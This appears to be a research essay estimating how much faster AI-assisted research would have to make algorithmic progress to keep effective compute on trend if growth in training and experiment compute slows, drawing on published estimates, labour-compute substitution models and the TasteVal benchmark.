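In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that these algorithms inflate estimates of progress but thinks the effect on companies' estimates is small. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms without needing many more chips. Davidson illustrates the inflation in estimates with invented numbers.

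Suppose a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025. In 2026 it has better algorithms and trains a new model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To match the new model with the 2025 algorithms, it would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP. The gain from better algorithms is 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3x.

If the company instead had no extra compute in 2026 and used the new algorithms with the old 10²⁵ FLOP, the resulting model would be weaker. The 2025 algorithms could match it with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the same advance would be equivalent to only a 2.5x increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress with fixed compute is about three quarters as fast as with growing compute.

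In most slowdown scenarios, compute still grows. If the algorithmic gain in Davidson's example changes smoothly with compute on a logarithmic scale, it would be about 3.2x with compute growth of 2.5x and about 2.8x with growth of 1.49x. In the second case, algorithms would improve about 15% more slowly.

The correction is largest for estimates with an old baseline, such as the LSTM. A company that compares this year's algorithms with last year's avoids most of it, because both sets already include the Transformer. Davidson thinks companies probably make such comparisons every few months. If compute grows 3x a year, it grows only about 1.3x in three months, so greater scale can inflate the result only slightly.

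Davidson's reply is persuasive for recent measurements inside companies, if the measurements really work this way. It is a much weaker defense of the long historical estimates. He asks companies to publish the results of both calculations, which would show how much algorithmic progress depends on growing compute.

### Reports of 10x a year

Davidson mentions rumours of efficiency gains of 10x a year at AI companies and guesses that the figure comes from comparing new algorithms with the previous year's. Outsiders cannot check what it covers without the data behind it. If growing compute inflated the figure by the same proportion as in his example, the gain with fixed compute would be about 5.8x a year.

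Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had earlier given a public guess, in 2025, of about 4x a year. The essay that discusses nanochat calls this doubtful, because 4x a year for seven years would mean a 16,000-fold improvement, while it estimates that better learning algorithms have added less than 10x since 2018, not counting the Transformer. It suggests that some gains may be counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and connecting them reduces the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring the share back to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but an outsider who assumes the usual 60% when estimating the growth of compute has already counted it.

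Amodei may not have meant that 4x held for all seven years. He said progress had probably sped up since 2020, when a paper from his team suggested 1.68x a year. His figure may also include better data, which the essay puts in a separate category.

### Which estimates come from before AI help

The algorithmic multiplier compares progress with what researchers would achieve without AI, so the starting rate should include little AI help. The estimates from Ho and colleagues and from Gundlach and colleagues meet this condition best because their data end in 2023, when language models did little AI research.

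*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and Scher's analysis include models released in 2025, when many researchers already used AI to write code. The rumours of 10x a year are from 2026 and are about companies where AI does a growing share of the research. If AI already made algorithms improve 1.3 times as fast, a measured rate of 10x a year would have been 5.9x without AI help.

AI help is only one possible reason that recent estimates are higher. Developers began training models to reason in 2024, and they have spent billions of dollars on better data. Both would raise the rate of improvement even if people did all the research. With today's methods, the rate without AI help may therefore lie between the older and newer estimates.

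### Three rates for the calculations

No single estimate is reliable enough to use alone. Three rates cover most of the plausible range:

| Algorithmic progress a year | Orders of magnitude a year | Growth in effective compute if training compute grows 4x | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.30 | 8x | Experiments that remove individual innovations |
| 3x | 0.48 | 12x | Formula fitted to models from 2012 to 2023 |
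| 10x | 1.00 | 40x | Epoch AI's guess for all stages of training, and reports from companies |

The middle rate is the best starting point for research without AI help, because it comes from a broad set of models that predate most of that help. The 2x rate is lower in case part of the historical progress came from growing compute. The 10x rate may be closer to the current pace at leading companies, but it is probably too high for research without AI help.

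## The multiplier needed on algorithmic progress

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so faster growth in efficiency can make up for slower growth in training compute. In an early analysis of the limits to compute growth, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that better hardware and algorithms were promising but unlikely to offset a slowdown fully. The speedup needed in algorithmic progress depends on how much compute growth is lost and how fast algorithms were already improving.

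### Deriving the formula

Suppose training compute grew by a factor of C_old each year before the slowdown and grows by a factor of C_new each year after it. Let A be the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year without AI help. Before the slowdown, effective compute grew by a factor of C_old × A each year.

After the slowdown, algorithms improve *m* times as fast. Because speed here is logarithmic, their yearly factor becomes Aᵐ. Effective compute stays on its old trend if

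C_new × Aᵐ = C_old × A

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log C_new + *m* log A = log C_old + log A

and solving for *m* gives the required multiplier:

*m* = 1 + (log C_old − log C_new) / log A

The numerator is the compute growth lost each year, and the denominator is the progress from a year of unaided research. The fraction is the number of extra years of research progress developers must make each calendar year to offset the loss.

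In the main case, compute growth falls from 4x a year to 1.49x, the rate at which chips become cheaper, and algorithms improve 3x a year without AI help. Combined growth was previously 4 × 3 = 12x a year. To maintain that with compute growing only 1.49x, algorithms would have to improve 12 ÷ 1.49 = 8.05x a year. In orders of magnitude, the slowdown removes 0.60 − 0.17 = 0.43 a year, and unaided research adds 0.48. The required multiplier is therefore 1 + 0.43/0.48, or about 1.9, which means researchers would have to achieve in one year what used to take them almost 23 months.

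If research did not speed up, effective compute would grow 1.49 × 3 = 4.5x a year, which is 60% of the old pace.

The formula doesn't require knowing how effective compute translates into capability. Whitfill and colleagues write the length of tasks AI systems can complete as an unspecified function of effective compute. They show that task length's growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of compute and algorithms, multiplied by a number that measures how strongly task length responds to effective compute. If effective compute follows its old path exactly, task length does too, whatever the function is.

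### The requirement in each scenario

The required multiplier varies with the size of the slowdown and with the unaided rate of algorithmic progress:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Algorithms improve 2x a year | 3x a year | 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4x to 2.5x | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| From 4x to 1.49x | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| From 4x to no growth | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| From 5x to 2.5x | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
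| From 5x to 1.49x | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| From 5x to no growth | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Early in a slowdown, a fairly small multiplier would be enough. When training runs reach their maximum useful length, growth in training compute might fall from 5x to 3.6x a year, which would take a multiplier of 1.3 to offset if algorithms improve 3x a year. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that growth would slow from 4.5x to about 3.5x, though possibly much lower. Offsetting a fall to 3.5x would take a multiplier of only 1.2. If chip supply then limits growth to 2.5x, the multiplier needed is 1.4 to 1.6, depending on the growth rate before the slowdown.

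The uncertainty about chip prices makes little difference. Across Epoch AI's 90% interval for price-performance growth, 1.36x to 1.66x a year, the multiplier needed in the main case falls only from 2.0 to 1.8.

The lag between chip purchases and the installed stock also makes the slowdown more gradual. If training compute follows the stock in the earlier example, where growth in purchases drops from 2.5x to 1.49x, the multiplier needed to hold the 4x trend is 1.4 before purchases slow. It rises to 1.7 in the first year afterwards and 1.8 in the next two, then approaches 1.9.

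### Why faster algorithms lower the requirement

In the main case, slower compute growth loses 0.43 orders of magnitude of progress a year, however fast algorithms improve. Unaided research takes 17 months to produce that much progress if algorithms improve 2x a year, 11 months at 3x, and 5 months at 10x. When algorithms improve quickly, compute growth accounts for a smaller share of total progress, so the slowdown is easier to offset.

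Redwood Research estimates that algorithms account for two thirds of progress. If that is right, algorithms improve 16x a year while compute grows 4x, and the required multiplier falls to just under 1.4.

Even a low multiplier can require fast algorithmic progress. If the unaided rate is 10x a year, a multiplier of 1.4 means that algorithms have to improve 27x a year. It is also uncertain whether people could keep up 10x a year without AI. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Progress of 10x a year would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency between them, although their designs are fairly similar. Better data could explain part of such a gain, and growing compute could explain another part, which would shrink if compute growth slowed.

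### If slower compute growth also slows algorithms

The main case ignores scale-dependent algorithms, whose gains arrive more slowly when compute grows more slowly.

Suppose that researchers without AI improve algorithms 3x a year when compute grows 4x a year, but only 2x a year when compute growth falls to 1.49x. Matching the old combined trend of 12x a year still requires algorithms to improve 12/1.49 = 8.05x a year. Since these researchers now achieve only 2x, the required multiplier is log 8.05 / log 2 = 0.906/0.301, or about 3.0.

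The multiplier would still be 1.9 when measured against the old 3x. The comparison with 2x is the relevant one for AI's contribution, because AI has to raise progress above what people would achieve under the new conditions. The table's figure of 2.4 is for a different case, in which algorithms had always improved 2x a year and the old trend was only 8x.

A drop from 3x to 2x a year is plausible but far from certain. It would happen if about half of algorithmic progress, on a logarithmic scale, slowed in proportion to compute growth and the rest continued as before. Gundlach and colleagues provide some evidence that the share is larger. They estimate that algorithmic gains over about a decade could be only 20x for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 3,360x at 2023 scale. On a logarithmic scale, the larger runs account for about 63% of the 3,360x gain. If future progress depended on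 scale to the same extent, unaided progress would fall to 1.8x a year and the required multiplier would be 3.4.

Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes about 20% of the progress over nine years to the Transformer, but notes that this could be too low if the design also made it easier to use more compute. If only that 20% depended on growing compute, the multiplier would be 2.2. The 15% reduction implied by Davidson's invented example also gives 2.2. Davidson's argument applies best to companies that compare their new algorithms with recent ones, so for them a multiplier between 2.2 and 3.0 seems more likely than one above 3.0.

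Researchers would still have improvements to find even if compute stopped growing. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) divides innovations into those that need large amounts of compute to help and those that do not. In experiments with small language models, the innovations that do not need large amounts of compute together saved up to 3.5x in compute. The compute-dependent ones made the smallest models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. The paper concludes that hardware limits could slow progress but would not prevent all algorithmic gains.

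### What a late or partial speedup costs

The required multiplier keeps effective compute on trend only if research speeds up as soon as compute growth slows. If compute growth falls from 4x to 1.49x a year and the research speedup starts a year later, effective compute ends that year 4 ÷ 1.49 = 2.7x below trend, which is about five months of growth at the old rate.

A multiplier of 1.9 from the second year onward stops the gap from growing but does not close it. To catch up, researchers have to replace each new year's lost compute growth and also work off the earlier loss. If the slowdown lasts *d* years before research speeds up, and developers want to return to trend over the next *n* years, the main case requires

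*m* = 1 + 0.90 × (1 + *d*/*n*)

After a one-year delay, catching up within the next year takes a multiplier of 2.8, with algorithms improving about 22x. Spreading the recovery over two years lowers the multiplier to 2.3, and spreading it over five years lowers it to 2.1. After a three-year delay, effective compute is 19x below trend, and catching up within one year would take a multiplier of 4.6.

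A partial speedup also leaves a growing gap. With a multiplier of 1.5 instead of 1.9, effective compute grows 7.7x a year rather than 12x. After five years, it is 9x below trend, which is a delay of less than 11 months. With no speedup, the gap after five years is about 139x, or two years of progress.

Delays are longer for more distant milestones because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower pace. In Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, which uses OpenAI's spending projections, AI systems reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. These delays partly reflect an assumption that algorithmic progress slows when growth in compute for experiments slows, which would also increase the research labour required.

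### Can algorithms replace compute one for one?

Algorithmic progress might substitute one-for-one for compute at the mix developers have used so far, but not when they rely much more on algorithms. If algorithmic gains beyond the old pace are worth only half as much, on a logarithmic scale, as the compute they replace, researchers need twice as much extra progress, and the multiplier in the main case rises from 1.9 to 2.8. If those extra gains were worth nothing without more compute, as in the extreme model from Cunningham and colleagues, no multiplier would be enough.

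Whitfill and colleagues tested a related assumption, that better algorithms act like extra compute, on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the algorithms stay almost the same while training compute varies, so differences in performance mostly reflect compute. They plotted the logarithm of estimated task length against the logarithm of compute. If the assumption holds, the lines for the two families should have the same slope.

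The slopes were fairly similar. After allowing for different starting levels, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The lines levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because developers had trained models of different sizes on the same amount of text. Correcting for this raised that share to 95%.

The results support one-for-one substitution over about four orders of magnitude of compute. But both families use modern Transformers, so the test could not reveal a change in slope as large as the one between the LSTM and the Transformer. It also covers models from a period of fast compute growth, which leaves open how far algorithms can improve with little new compute.

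### Can the speedup last?

A multiplier of 1.9 has to hold every year for as long as compute growth stays low. If it instead started at 1.9 and declined steadily to 1 over five years, effective compute would end the period 12x below trend, a delay of about a year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a reason to expect such a decline. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further gain takes more work. Before AI contributed much, staff and compute grew fast enough to offset this and keep progress steady. To hold a faster pace without faster growth in compute, total research labour, human and AI, would have to grow faster than before, so a single jump in productivity would not be enough.

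There is little sign of a decline so far. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This suggests the speedup could continue, but Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, so its experience is weaker evidence about a period when compute is scarce.

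### Which trend should developers try to match?

The choice of target changes the answer more than any other measurable assumption. The main case uses only the old trend of 12x a year as its target, but recent progress may have been much faster. Epoch AI reports that the best scores on its capabilities index have risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

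Suppose developers want effective compute to grow at twice its old logarithmic rate, which is 144x a year. With compute growing 4x, algorithms would have to improve 36x a year, a multiplier of 3.3 on the logarithmic rate of the unaided 3x. Cotra uses the same reasoning to estimate that algorithms must improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, a range that corresponds to algorithms supplying between two thirds and half of the old growth. If compute then slows to 1.49x, the multiplier rises to 4.2. The slowdown itself still adds only 0.9, and the rest of the increase comes from the more ambitious target.

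This calculation assumes that people working without AI would still improve algorithms only 3x a year. If they could have doubled the overall pace by themselves, for example by inventing reasoning models and improving data, the unaided rate would be 36x. Further AI help would then have to speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of only 1.3 to make up for the slowdown. The required multiplier is therefore 1.3 if people caused the doubling and 4.2 if AI systems did.

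The most recent data make the choice of target harder still. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 base models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. The models' error in predicting a fixed sample of the company's code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This does not necessarily mean that effective compute also grows seven times as fast, but if it did, matching the new pace with compute growing only 1.49x a year would take a multiplier of about 15 on an unaided rate of algorithmic progress of 3x.

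## How much more research labour is needed when experiment compute slows too

Making algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast takes more than 1.9 times as much research labour. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether an idea will help a large model, so they compare models trained with and without it. These experiments run on the same kinds of chips as final training runs, and Epoch AI found that experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. When growth in the stock of chips slows, experiment compute also falls behind its old trend. Researchers then have to improve algorithms faster with fewer experiments than they would otherwise have had.

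### The uplift needed at the start

The conversion from labour uplift to algorithmic multiplier that Redwood Research uses comes from a formula with both inputs:

research effort = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If both inputs double, algorithms improve twice as fast. If only labour doubles, they improve 1.46 times as fast.

When compute growth first slows, experiment compute is still on its old trend, so labour has to supply the whole speedup. Labour uplift to the power 0.55 must equal 1.9, so the uplift must be 1.9^(1/0.55), or about 3.2.

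The exponents are guesses. Redwood also finds labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, with compute exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. The uplift needed at the start is 2.5 if the labour exponent is 0.7 and 8.5 if it is 0.3.

### As experiment compute falls behind

Suppose experiment compute grew 4x a year before the slowdown and grows 1.49x a year after it, just like training compute. After one year it is 4 ÷ 1.49 = 2.7x below its old trend. That alone cuts research effort by a factor of 2.7^0.45, or 1.56. To make up for it, labour has to rise by a further factor of 1.56^(1/0.55), or about 2.2, and the same again in each following year:

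| Years after the slowdown | Experiment compute compared with trend | Uplift needed, labour exponent 0.7 | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on trend | 2.5 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 2.7x below | 3.8 | 7.2 | 85 |
| 2 | 7.2x below | 5.8 | 16 | 850 |

Growth in the installed stock of chips slows only gradually after purchases slow, so the shortfall would take longer to build up than the table implies. A developer could also move chips from training runs to experiments, but it would then have less training compute and need a higher multiplier.

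### As ideas get harder to find

The table assumes that progress is no harder to sustain at the new speed than at the old one. But researchers find the easy improvements first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains a field can make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

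The usual way to describe this is a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it can be written as

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *R* / *A*^*β*

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *R* is research effort, *δ* is a constant, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As *A* rises, the same effort produces a lower growth rate, so effort has to grow as fast as *A*^*β* to keep the growth rate steady.

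The old trend gives an estimate of *β*. If the number of researchers grew 1.5x a year and experiment compute grew 4x, research effort grew by a factor of 1.5^0.55 × 4^0.45, or about 2.33, a year. If that growth kept algorithms improving at a steady 3x a year, 3^*β* must equal 2.33, so *β* is about 0.77.

To offset the slowdown, algorithms must improve 8.05x a year instead of 3x. Research effort then has to grow by 8.05^0.77, or about 5.0x a year. Growth in experiment compute now contributes only 1.49^0.45, or 1.2x, so labour has to contribute the remaining 4.2x. Labour has an exponent of 0.55, so total labour must grow by 4.2^(1/0.55), or about 13x a year.

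People supply 1.5x of that growth, so the uplift from AI has to grow by the remaining 9x. Slower growth in experiment compute accounts for 2.2x of this, as before. The other 4x comes from using up ideas faster. Starting from 3.2, the required uplift reaches 29 after one year and about 260 after two.

Those later figures are rough because Redwood trusts its formula only for changes of less than about 30x in either input, and the required uplift passes that limit after about a year.

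The estimate also depends on how quickly research staff grew under the old trend. Whitfill and colleagues use the growth in OpenAI's staff, 1.6x a year, which raises the required growth in total labour to 15x a year. Tadepalli uses the growth in staff at leading companies since late 2022, about 2.3x a year, which raises it to 30x. Faster staff growth raises the requirement because, if companies needed that many new researchers to keep progress steady, ideas must have been getting harder to find more quickly.

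Estimates of how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once provide another check on *β*. A *β* of 0.77 implies 1.3 doublings. Tadepalli estimates 1.07, and the published central estimates he collects range from about 0.8 to 4, including 1.9 for language models. If these returns applied to labour and experiments combined, total labour would have to grow about 25x a year at 1.07 doublings and 5x a year at 1.9.

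### Could AI labour grow fast enough?

No company could hire people at such a pace, but it might be able to add AI researchers that fast. The number of AI researchers of a given ability depends on how much compute the company has to run them and how efficiently they use it. If that compute grows 1.49x a year and efficiency improves 8.05x a year, AI labour grows 12x a year, as fast as effective compute.

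That is just short of the 13x required. The gap would not keep widening, because if algorithms improve a little more slowly, ideas also run out more slowly. Suppose AI does nearly all the research and algorithms improve by a factor of *x* each year. Labour then grows 1.49*x* a year, and progress is steady when

*x*^0.77 = (1.49*x*)^0.55 × 1.49^0.45

This simplifies to *x*^0.22 = 1.49, so *x* is about 6.1. Algorithms would improve 6.1x a year, a multiplier of 1.6, and effective compute would grow 9.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 89% of the old pace.

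The outcome depends heavily on the exponents. With a labour exponent of 0.7, total labour needs to grow only 5.6x a year, and AI labour could more than keep up. With an exponent of 0.3, total labour would have to grow about 400x a year.

AI labour may also grow more slowly than effective compute, because extra copies of an AI researcher duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an online essay, discounts extra researchers with an exponent of 0.7 when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 people and 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. At an exponent of 0.7, 12x as many copies provide only 5.7x as much labour. Applying the same discount to past hiring also lowers the required growth in labour, but only to about 11x a year. Faster or more capable copies would avoid some of this loss.

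Efficiency gains in training may not carry over fully to running models. Tadepalli combines four estimates, focusing mainly on the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score, and finds that the efficiency of running models improves 2.5x a year. If that improvement sped up by the same factor of 1.9, AI labour would grow about 8.5x a year.

AI systems that do research also need chips to run. If a company moved a fifth of its experiment compute to running them, research effort would fall by about 10% before counting the work those systems did.

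AI also has to be able to do nearly all of the work. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, so the tasks that only people can do eventually hold back the rest. But he finds that AI is taking over tasks quickly enough that efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of his simulations.

Tadepalli tests whether progress would keep accelerating with no growth in compute or staff, which is harder than keeping to an old trend. It does in 49% of his simulations, but his model leaves out experiment compute, so it doesn't show how much a shortage of it would matter. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such an acceleration would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reported gains since the launch of coding agents suggest about 9%, though the figure seems to have been rising.

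Under the middle assumptions, if AI could do nearly all research tasks, its labour could offset most of the slowdown for a long time, but probably not all of it.

### If chips limit the gain from labour

Redwood's formula has no upper limit. With enough extra labour, researchers could reach any speed on a fixed stock of chips. Economists often use a more general formula in which one input can't fully replace another, known as constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

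*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*Y* is the speed of algorithmic progress, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is labour and *α* is the weight on compute. *Y*, *K* and *L* all start at 1. *ρ* measures how easily labour can replace compute. As *ρ* approaches zero, the formula becomes similar to Redwood's.

If *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks toward zero as labour grows. With compute fixed at 1, only the first term is left, and the speed of progress approaches

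cap = *α*^(1/*ρ*)

With equal weights, *α* is 0.5, so the cap is 0.5^(−5) = 32 when *ρ* is −0.2 and 0.5^(−2.5) = 5.7 when *ρ* is −0.4. On the same chips, algorithms could never improve more than 32 or 5.7 times as fast as they do now, no matter how many researchers a company had or how fast they worked.

Both caps are well above 1.9, so they make little difference at first. With equal weights, the starting uplift is 3.6 if there is no cap, 4.0 if the cap is 32 and 4.5 if it is 5.7.

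The caps matter more as time passes. Again assuming equal weights and the old trend, research effort has to grow about 5.5x a year to hold a multiplier of 1.9, while experiment compute grows only 1.49x. The cap on what unlimited labour could achieve also grows 1.49x a year, so the required effort soon exceeds it, after about 10 months with a starting cap of 5.7 and about 26 months with a starting cap of 32. After that, no amount of labour would keep effective compute on its old trend.

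The value of *ρ* therefore matters a lot, and the best-known estimates come from other industries. Epoch AI cited an estimate from US manufacturing that corresponds to −0.4. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economic estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would mean caps between about 2 and 100.

Forethought argues that the true cap for AI research is high. Researchers can run a smaller experiment, stop a failing one early or design a better one, and factories have no equivalent. Forethought thinks these options make a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Industrial estimates also come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed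 how much progress would speed up if every researcher at a company were as good as its best instead of its median, and the median guess was 6x.

Better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, as long as those experiments do not need more capable models. Forethought concludes that *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0 and that compute would probably not hold back the early stages of rapid automated research. But even a *ρ* of −0.2 greatly reduces the speedup from a large increase in labour. A thousandfold increase would speed up progress 32 times if *ρ* were 0, which sets no cap, but about 10 times if *ρ* were −0.2, which caps the speedup at 32.

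*Slow corporations* supports a high cap with a thought experiment. It imagines three companies that each use the same total compute, 10 million years of work by one H100 chip:

| Company | Time available | Researchers | Quality of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | median at a leading AI company |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | similar to a leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | among the world's 100 best |

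Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp does in its year, even with the same compute. By the essay's guess, NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp. The essay argues that if having less labour slows progress this much, having more should speed it up about as much. AutomatedCorp should then progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times.

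The weak point is the assumption that gains and losses are symmetrical. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would grow much less wheat, but a hundred times the usual amount would not help it grow much more. The essay considers this example and argues that AI research has worked across a more than ten-millionfold range of compute since 2012 without labour or compute becoming a hard limit.

Critics answer that the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs. That number has not grown nearly as much as compute, because the largest runs have grown too. In the comments on *Slow corporations*, one critic doubts that researchers could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which were too weak to learn to reason. Forethought replies that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer over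 the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress.

If the critics are right, the shortage of experiment compute in the earlier table mostly disappears, because training runs also grow more slowly in a slowdown and a company can still run as many near-frontier experiments as before. But extra labour would also be worth much less, and the multiplier of 1.9 might be unattainable from the start.

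Only one study has estimated substitution directly from AI companies' behaviour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that time, so they measured how far the companies shifted from labour to compute in response to estimate the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, there is no cap. Values of 0.83 and 0.71 correspond to *ρ* of −0.2 and −0.4.

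Counting raw compute gives an estimated elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace chips. Counting near-frontier experiments instead gives −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour is useless without more experiments.

The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second result badly wrong. The assumption also conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

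Forethought gives convincing reasons to expect a higher cap than in manufacturing, but its estimates of the cap are mostly based on intuition. A cap above 10 seems more likely than one near 5. Even so, such a cap could make it impossible to offset a long slowdown with labour alone.

### Forecasts in which compute matters most

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast for slower compute growth goes further and leaves out labour, using the Jones model with experiment compute as the only input to research. In the long run, algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute both grow half as fast on a logarithmic scale, so does the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

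In the main case, compute growth falls to 29% of its old logarithmic rate. Under the compute-only model, algorithmic progress would eventually fall from 3x a year to about 1.4x, and effective compute would grow only 2.0x a year. Under the fitted Jones model with labour included, algorithmic progress without AI help would fall less, to about 1.7x a year, and effective compute would grow 2.5x a year.

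Whitfill and colleagues chose the compute-only version partly because it is simple, and they point out that it rules out by assumption any rapid self-improvement driven by AI labour. When they added human labour in an appendix, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because the number of human staff was growing much more slowly than compute. They did not include AI labour, which could grow far faster.

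The four-year delay for month-long tasks described earlier comes from the compute-only model. The delays get longer if each gain in effective compute adds less to task length than the last, and the paper reports weak evidence of this. In that case, 50% reliability on week-long tasks is delayed by seven years instead of two. These are reasonable estimates of the delay from a compute slowdown if AI adds little to research, and probably too pessimistic otherwise.

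The AI Futures Model, from the group behind AI 2027, does include AI labour. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its developers, the model normally predicts full automation of coding in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later. In a run where training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, full automation of coding arrives in 2039, about twelve years after that date instead of three, and superintelligence takes well over five more years.

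The delay depends heavily on when the freeze starts. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029 instead, coding is fully automated in March 2031, only about a year later than without a freeze. By 2029, AI systems are already close to automating coding, so the lost experiments have less time to add up. The step after that still takes about four years.

Two assumptions in the model explain much of the delay. The first is that a tenfold increase in experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold (an exponent of 0.40, close to Redwood's 0.45). The second is that a hundredfold increase in coding labour only doubles research effort, and no increase can raise it more than 15-fold. Experiment compute therefore accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in research effort before AI contributes much.

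A complete freeze is harsher than the main case, where compute still grows 1.49x a year, but it suggests that the timing of a slowdown matters as much as its size. If AI can already do most research when the slowdown starts, it could make up for much of the lost compute. An earlier slowdown could also delay the AI systems needed to offset it.

### Getting more from each experiment

These forecasts might be too pessimistic if AI systems learn more than people do from the same experiment compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The AI system being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same in every test, wrote the code and ran the experiments. This separated skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming.

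Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who used the same coding system. For each task, they compared how much compute the AI and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time and the AI needed 20, the AI had a compute multiplier of 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the best models had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

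A multiplier of 2.3 would replace about ten months of lost growth in experiment compute in the main case. To keep replacing the 2.7x lost every year, the multiplier would have to double every 8.4 months. The recent pace is much faster, but the earlier pace would have covered only about 60% of the loss on a logarithmic scale.

Adding this gain to the labour uplift in Redwood's formula would double-count it, because labour uplift already covers everything AI does for researchers, including helping them choose better experiments. TasteVal is more useful as evidence on whether a fixed stock of chips sets a hard limit. If AI can get more than twice as much from each hour of compute as a good human researcher, the limit is further away than you would expect from the number of chips.

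The evidence is weaker for leading companies' research than for small tasks. TasteVal's tasks have quick, reliable scores and need only one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The best human researchers also repeated experiments more often than the AI systems did, to check whether a small gain was due to chance.

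The best result that models reached with the full 40 hours, relative to the expert's, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. AI systems have become much quicker at matching an expert's result but have improved more slowly at going beyond it, and researchers at the frontier need results that nobody has reached before.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most of the better ones combined known methods, and none contained a component that was not already in the published literature. Neither did the human experts' submissions, so the short tasks may partly explain this result. The benchmark does not test how well models choose which problems to work on.

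Some of the limits have the opposite effect. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, so a company could afford to let AI spend much longer thinking about each experiment. In one test, making an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think more between experiments raised its compute efficiency by a factor of 1.38 and cost 53% more, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no gain.

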